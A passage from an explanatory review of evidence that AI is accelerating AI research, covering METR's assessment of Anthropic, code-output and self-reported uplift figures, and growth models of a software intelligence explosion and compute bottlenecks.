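dprkay's own view is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The data can't establish this, because there are few models and the uncertainty about each score is large. dprkay also mentions another possible distortion: people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, which could make index scores follow straight lines whatever the true pace.

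Opus models alone are improving even faster, at about 35 points a year. That pace can't last unless Mythos models also start improving faster, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake them. dprkay thinks part of the Opus gain may come from catching up to Mythos, since Anthropic can train Opus models on Mythos outputs.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI would account for a speed-up to about 1.7 times the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure and use it to forecast when AI will replace human researchers.

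There is much less public evidence for the 80% estimate than for the acceleration itself. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing material includes measures of intermediate steps in AI development, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

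Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. So the 80% is an informed judgement by people who saw unusually good evidence, but outsiders can't check how they reached it.

Some interviewees gave other explanations for the faster progress. According to dprkay, METR's report quotes eleven researchers. One named hiring as the biggest cause, another named it as one of the two biggest, and a third favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

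Another possible explanation for Anthropic's faster progress is that it got the same one-time benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's models caused most of that acceleration. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 change because they weren't good enough yet.

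This is a strong objection to crediting AI with starting the acceleration. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors influenced the change in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. METR is right only if those other factors have faded and AI's help has grown enough to replace them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes METR's finding similarly and notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

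A second acceleration at OpenAI would be useful evidence. The company has already had its gain from reasoning training, so a new one would be much harder to explain that way.

### More code is not equally more progress

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report states that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who analysed Anthropic's own figures, reports that code output per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

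Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics to estimate the effect. Assume that researchers spent half their time coding before AI:

> research output = √code × √other work

If code grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this "researcher uplift", meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.8 times as fast at everything.

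This formula makes a particular assumption about how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Changing that assumption makes surprisingly little difference:

| How well code can replace other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| As in the formula above | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
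| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as AI speeds it up. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would leave them much more time for other work. If code replaces other work well, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same total. Kwa also rules out the extreme case in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because researchers who allocated their time sensibly would then never produce more than twice as much code, however fast AI made coding.

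The larger uncertainty is whether the new code is worth as much as the old. AI may speed up routine code much more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, which lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.

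Some new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the links between tasks in a project, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. People wouldn't have bothered to do either by hand. If half of the code left after the adjustment for length were worthless, useful code would have increased only 2.2-fold, and the first formula would give a researcher uplift of about 1.5.

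Even that figure would overstate the effect on AI progress, since research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research labour has slightly more influence than compute. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast, while an uplift of 1.5 makes it only about 1.2 times as fast. Both results are consistent with the same eightfold growth in code.

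Kwa's central estimate for researcher uplift is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. The analysis leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa also doubts that longer code explains most of the growth in output, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

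### People misjudge how much AI helps them

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

That result is now a poor guide to how useful AI is. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some had little practice with AI tools. Kwa reports that respondents to a later METR survey put the benefit of AI at around twofold on average, and that METR could no longer run a similar trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance is good evidence that developers value the tools, but the people in the 2025 trial also thought AI was helping them.

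METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey. Suppose someone uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Their speed has increased 20-fold, but if the chart is only as useful as two hours of ordinary work, the value of that hour has only doubled. Someone who reports the 20-fold gain may be accurate about speed and still greatly overstate the effect on research.

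Anthropic's staff have given rising estimates of the speedup from AI. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold among heavy users in late 2025. Kwa reports a median of fourfold in a March 2026 survey, and Cotra mentions informal reports of about twelvefold in the autumn. Cotra notes that twelvefold is close to the increase in research labour that doubling overall progress might require.

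*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts the March figure. It recommends surveying employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift", then correcting for low-value tasks they would not have done without AI. The twelvefold figure needs the same corrections. The rise from twofold to twelvefold probably reflects greater use and more capable models, but the groups and questions differed too much to measure a trend.

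The available figures for Anthropic measure different things, so they don't have to agree:

| What increased | Size of increase |
|---|---|
| Code per contributor, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Staff's informal estimates, autumn 2026 | about 12 times |
| Researcher uplift from coding agents, Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times |
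| Yearly gain on the capability index, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |

The index gain is the most relevant to the claim because it measures how fast the models improve. The other figures are about the work that goes into improving them.

### What Anthropic has said about its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, meeting the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI development. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than compute or some other input.

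During 2026, Anthropic's public statements moved closer to reporting that AI had doubled the pace of research. In April, its documentation for Mythos Preview stated that acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI and came mainly from engineering, not research judgement. In August, its risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

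The public version of the August report put the acceleration below two, without showing how close to two it was. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

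METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In its review of the previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) had also criticised an internal survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence that wasn't in the report.

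In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. That isn't certain, because METR compared progress with the average pace before October 2025, while the threshold is based on the fastest sustained pace, which could give a lower figure. But the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could meet the threshold even if its measured pace of progress had not yet doubled.

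### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Published data from OpenAI and Google are less useful for measuring acceleration, but they give some idea of what AI can do inside those companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares their internal results with popular projections of AI's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

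At an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from capability-index scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

This is good evidence against assuming that benchmark progress carries over directly to real research. It is weaker evidence against METR's acceleration estimate, which concerns how fast models improve, not how long they can work alone. A model that can reliably do only one-hour tasks could still speed up a laboratory if researchers gave it hundreds of them a day.

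Spending at OpenAI suggests that its researchers use AI heavily. dprkay estimates from a graph the company published that daily AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in value between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. That figure may be the price OpenAI charges customers rather than its own cost. It also doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make progress.

### Public models still lack research judgement

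In its update of 20 November, METR tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's earlier set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. Before the update, the length of task that the best models could complete had been doubling about every four months, or roughly eightfold a year.

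The models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the experiments with self-improving systems, which worked mainly where a machine could check the answers.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended tasks. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so these results are more direct evidence than a coding score. They cover only public models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may do better. But METR's assessment of the company found a similar limit. AI there could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

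## Does each improvement make the next one come sooner?

Nobody knows yet whether each improvement in AI would make the next one come sooner, because two effects oppose each other. Better AI supplies more research labour, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if research labour grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

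*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that write papers. At first, a company's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same computers can run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. The table compares two cases. In the first, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the second, it needs one and a half times as many.

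| | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down in one and speeds up in the other. Progress keeps the same pace when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers also doubles.

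Acceleration of this kind has happened before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The acceleration stopped in the late twentieth century, when people in richer countries had fewer children. Farming was still improving, but the extra food no longer led to more people. An AI feedback loop could stop in the same way, for example if a company used its more efficient software to serve customers instead of doing research.

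### The growth model

Economists describe the contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Ord gives it in this form:

> yearly increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much effort researchers duplicate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them get in each other's way or do the same work.

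The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a human research team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain falls to about 71% of its earlier level each time efficiency doubles.

The result can change when AI supplies the labour:

1. The amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency, so L = C × A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.
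2. Putting this into the equation gives: yearly increase in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
3. With compute fixed, dividing both sides by A shows that percentage growth is proportional to A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, percentage growth rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. To keep percentage growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so one doubling of labour can support λ/β doublings of efficiency. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

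The letter r causes some confusion because Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, Ord's r is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.

### A small difference adds up

Suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and that λ is 0.6. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before:

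| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 5.6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 6.7 months | 15 months | 100 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take less than four years if r is 1.2 and more than eight if r is 0.8. But the length of the second doubling differs by only about a month between the two cases, so an observer would need very precise measurements to tell them apart early on.

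Duplicated effort makes both acceleration and slowdown milder. Eth and Davidson leave it out of their main calculation, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last if r is 3, and 35% longer if r is 0.7. If λ is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last for an r of 3, and 20% longer for an r of 0.7.

A loop that never accelerates could still change AI a great deal, because progress can be fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Later years bring much smaller gains.

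### What past research suggests about r

Forethought, the research organisation that published both 2025 papers, estimates r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency grows by 28% a year and research effort by 7%, r is roughly 28 ÷ 7 = 4. Eth and Davidson use these numbers for algorithms in general, with growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees as a rough measure of effort, and they advise particular caution about the result.

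The other estimates they use come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so it could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, which weights a student's first paper and a leading researcher's tenth equally.

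The image recognition estimate also measures how efficiently people can *train* a system, while the growth model depends on how efficiently a company can *run* AI researchers. This difference may not matter much, because OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They think that counting improvements made after the main training run, such as better harnesses, could as much as double r, and that counting new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' compute also grew each year and may have produced some of the past gains. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and they affect the answer as much as the data do.

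On this basis, Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance that software progress alone would accelerate, assuming that AI can do all AI research and compute stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 50%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

These ranges are wider than they look, as the next table shows. It gives the time ten doublings would take if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

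| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 295 years |
| 0.5 | 61 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 2 | 28 months |
| 3.6 | 22 months |

Raising r from 2 to 3.6 saves only six months, because the first few doublings take most of the time. Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 adds more than half a century. So the evidence is consistent both with very rapid acceleration and with a burst of progress that soon fades.

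r also would not stay constant, because it has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given amount of hardware allows. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They point out, as Greenblatt does, that a brain learns with far less computation than the largest training runs use, so AI training could probably still become much more efficient.

AI could also help to design better chips and, with robots, to build them. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 65% that chip design alone would sustain acceleration, and about 80% that chip production alone would. The r values of loops that work together add up, so the estimate for all three loops combined is higher, at about 90%. The extra loops make acceleration more likely, but it would not necessarily be fast, because building chips takes much longer than copying software.

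*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to a whole economy, where progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. No real economy could do this, but the simulation shows how strongly these feedback loops reinforce one another. The result depends on the paper's assumptions about past trends in AI, so it doesn't settle what r is.

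### More researchers or better ones?

The growth model treats research labour as a single quantity. If efficiency doubles, so does the company's research labour, and with enough doublings the company can match any human team. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls one implication of this implausible, namely that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers.

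Its own model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Raising efficiency is like adding more researchers, while raising capability lets them do tasks they couldn't do before.

Eth and Davidson treat any new ability as equivalent to the efficiency gain that would help research by the same amount. That works if enough extra labour can always replace a missing ability. If it can't, a high r measured from efficiency data overstates the case for acceleration. This problem is especially serious for a machine of average adaptability, since extra efficiency would let it do more work at the same level of ability.

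Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises a similar concern about experiments. In the simple model, thinking alone drives progress, so its results will be too favourable if research also needs large amounts of compute.

A more precise estimate of r would not settle the long-term outcome. Ord points out that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the shape of the whole curve. Returns could be high now and fall later, or the reverse. He counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for acceleration. On LessWrong, one reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper worried that its formal presentation would make crude estimates look more reliable than they are.

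### A reproduction number for AI

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Mikhail Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

> reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ rise in difficulty

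Suppose an AI system becomes 1% better at research, which could make later research 1.5% more productive. Only 60% of that benefit reaches the next system, because some ideas fail their tests and others wait for someone to check them, so the gain is 0.9%. Further progress has also become 0.75% harder. The reproduction number is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, so improvements build on one another. If only 40% of the benefit got through, the number would be 0.8 and their effect would fade.

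In the growth model, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up progress by λ% through extra labour and slows it by β% because ideas get harder to find. If none of the benefit is lost, the reproduction number equals r, which is λ/β.

Burtsev's version adds the share of the benefit that is passed on, which depends on the company as well as the model. A laboratory could cross the threshold by testing ideas faster, even if its AI had not improved. It wouldn't have to remove people, because a team that quickly checks and uses what AI produces can pass on more of the benefit than an autonomous system whose work often fails.

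In this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be fast when the number is below 1, or slow when it is above 1. Researchers can't tell which case applies from a steep rise in benchmark scores. They would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each gain helps later work and how much harder that work becomes. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition for their model of the wider economy, but leave estimating it from data to future work.

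The time between generations limits how fast the effect can build up. Suppose a company unexpectedly gets 10 points ahead of the path it was on. With a reproduction number of 1.2, that lead can grow to at most 12 points after one generation and 14.4 after two, however much research the company does in between. If a generation takes six months, the lead needs almost two years to double.

Growing difficulty can also end the process. Burtsev places today's systems at 0 and the limit of current methods at 1, and assumes that difficulty rises as 2 ÷ (1 − position). If the real gain stayed at 5 on the same scale, the reproduction number would start at 2.5, then fall to 1 at position 0.6 and 0.5 at 0.8. Improvements would stop building on one another well before they reached the limit, unless someone found a new method that raised the limit. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible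 for any single approach to AI.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared tools and former employees. This raises the number to 1.1, although neither laboratory would exceed 1 alone. Studying one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that spans the industry.

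### Does science show that the loop is slow?

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system. Its discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and mathematics, which help scientists discover more. Yet in his view science has advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. He thought this was because discoveries get harder to make, large fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. He expected a self-improving AI to meet similar obstacles.

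Yudkowsky replied the same year that the world economy also builds on its own results and has grown exponentially. This is a good answer to the claim that such systems can advance only at a steady pace, but growth at a constant percentage isn't acceleration. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky himself presents the economy's record as an argument for a middle position, which he attributes to Robin Hanson. On that view, AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system would get far ahead of the others.

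His own case for increasing returns begins with evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence didn't require ever larger amounts of natural selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about software, because natural selection doesn't try the easiest ideas first, as researchers often do.

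Yudkowsky's other argument is stronger. People could never use agriculture, science or computers to redesign their own brains, but an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own ability to make discoveries. He concludes that its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history.

The growth model supports Yudkowsky on this point. When people do the research, better technology doesn't automatically produce more researchers. If research effort doubles every ten years, output doubles 1.2 times a decade with an r of 1.2 and 0.8 times with an r of 0.8. Growth is steady in both cases, so the steady progress that Chollet describes could occur with r above or below 1. That progress shows what happens when the supply of researchers grows at its own pace, but with AI doing research, better technology would also increase that supply.

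But Chollet's reasons for expecting slow progress still apply. Coordination problems lower λ, and harder discoveries raise β. AI researchers may coordinate better than people because they can directly share what they know, but copies of one model may also duplicate more work because they tend to have the same ideas. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, but Yudkowsky's doesn't show that λ is larger than β.

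### How far METR's result changes the odds

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This is the first substantial evidence about this loop from a leading company. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, because it is already better at this work than he had realised and is improving faster. But he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

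To explain the difference, he divides the loop into three stages:

| Stage | How Davidson's view changed |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of compute could still limit it |
| More research effort produces better AI | A little stronger |

At the first stage, a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. At the second stage, some economists had expected a lack of compute to stop almost all progress, however much labour AI added. A doubling of progress that comes mostly from labour rules out that extreme view, but compute could still limit progress later.

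In the third stage, ideas get harder to find. But Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration happened because progress became easier for a while, for example through reinforcement learning. People who doubt that AI caused much of the acceleration should attribute more of it to this easier progress, because something must have caused it.

That reasoning is sound for the recent past but less convincing as a forecast. One very productive technique can speed up progress for a year or two without making the next technique any easier to find. If reinforcement learning explains much of the change, the returns to research may already be falling again.

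A single speed-up, even a doubling of the pace, can't show whether r is above 1. The evidence would be stronger if AI's contribution kept raising the pace over several generations of models while compute grew no faster than before.

Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way", and he is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues are. He adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further.

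## Could limited compute or slow experiments stop the acceleration?

Limited compute could eventually stop the acceleration, but probably not early on. The growth model assumes that thinking alone improves software. In practice, researchers usually have to train an AI model, sometimes a large one, to find out whether a new idea works. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't give them more chips for testing their ideas.

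Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. AIs that do research also run on chips, so running them leaves less compute for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question of how to divide chips among these uses to future research.

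### How far can thinking replace experiments?

A researcher with more time to think can design a better experiment, stop a failing one early or try the idea on a smaller model. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is 0, work needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra labour can make up for a lack of compute.

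If compute stays fixed and the two inputs count equally, a standard formula gives the speed of progress compared with today:

> speed = (½ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose research labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8, times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, it is √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If labour and compute must be used in fixed proportions, progress doesn't speed up at all, because the extra researchers have nothing to test their ideas on.

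| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The last three rows look similar after a tenfold increase in labour but very different after a thousandfold increase. An early speed-up is therefore weak evidence of how soon compute will become a serious limit.

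A company also couldn't keep progressing at the ceiling's pace without more compute, because ideas get harder to find. Even with an elasticity of 1, acceleration is harder than the simple growth model implies, because doubling labour alone counts as only half a doubling of total research effort. The returns to research, r, must therefore exceed 2 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of two-thirds, which cuts the returns to labour to a third and puts them below the threshold for acceleration. Eth and Davidson had already lowered their estimate of r to allow for compute, so dividing it by three would count part of compute's effect twice.

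### Two readings of the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of how easily compute can replace labour in AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can easily replace labour.

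With compute itself as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means that limited compute would put no ceiling on progress. The elasticity fell to −0.10 when compute was replaced by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more of these experiments.

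An invented example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff buys 100 times as much. Its compute per worker has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so the elasticity is 2. But if its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train, the company can run only as many large experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced any of these experiments with labour despite their higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

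Which reading is right depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size, and the data can't show whether they do. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how companies change that number. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

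The estimate based on compute itself has better data, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of this check qualitatively similar, yet an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of progress. In this case the ceiling is very high, at about 300 times today's pace.

No better estimate has appeared since. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

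### Is a factory a good guide?

Economists have much better data on other industries than on AI. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research, software progress would be limited to roughly six times its present speed. Epoch AI used this figure to argue that an explosion driven by software alone could end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

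Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every employee to the level of the best one would make progress six times as fast. AI researchers can also test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size, which has no equivalent in a factory.

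More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. This is a strong reply if small experiments are good enough, but it fails if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Forethought answers that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of these large experiments the world could run fell.

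On balance, Forethought puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. It estimates that a shortage of compute would make little difference while total research labour was 10 to 1,000 times what people contribute, and a big difference at 100,000 times or more. The table above shows a threefold gap in speed at 1,000 times, so "little" understates the effect at the upper end of the first range. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. METR found no evident bottleneck to Anthropic's progress over the next year.

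Compute will grow too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. But shortages of power or capital, or local opposition, may slow this growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1 and labour grows much faster than compute, compute will increasingly limit the rate of progress.

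### How much labour does a doubling take?

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled, to estimate how much AI must have increased research labour. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to more than double its pace to double the total. For example, if software used to supply half of all progress, it must become three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If it supplied two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
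2. Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1. Labour must then rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
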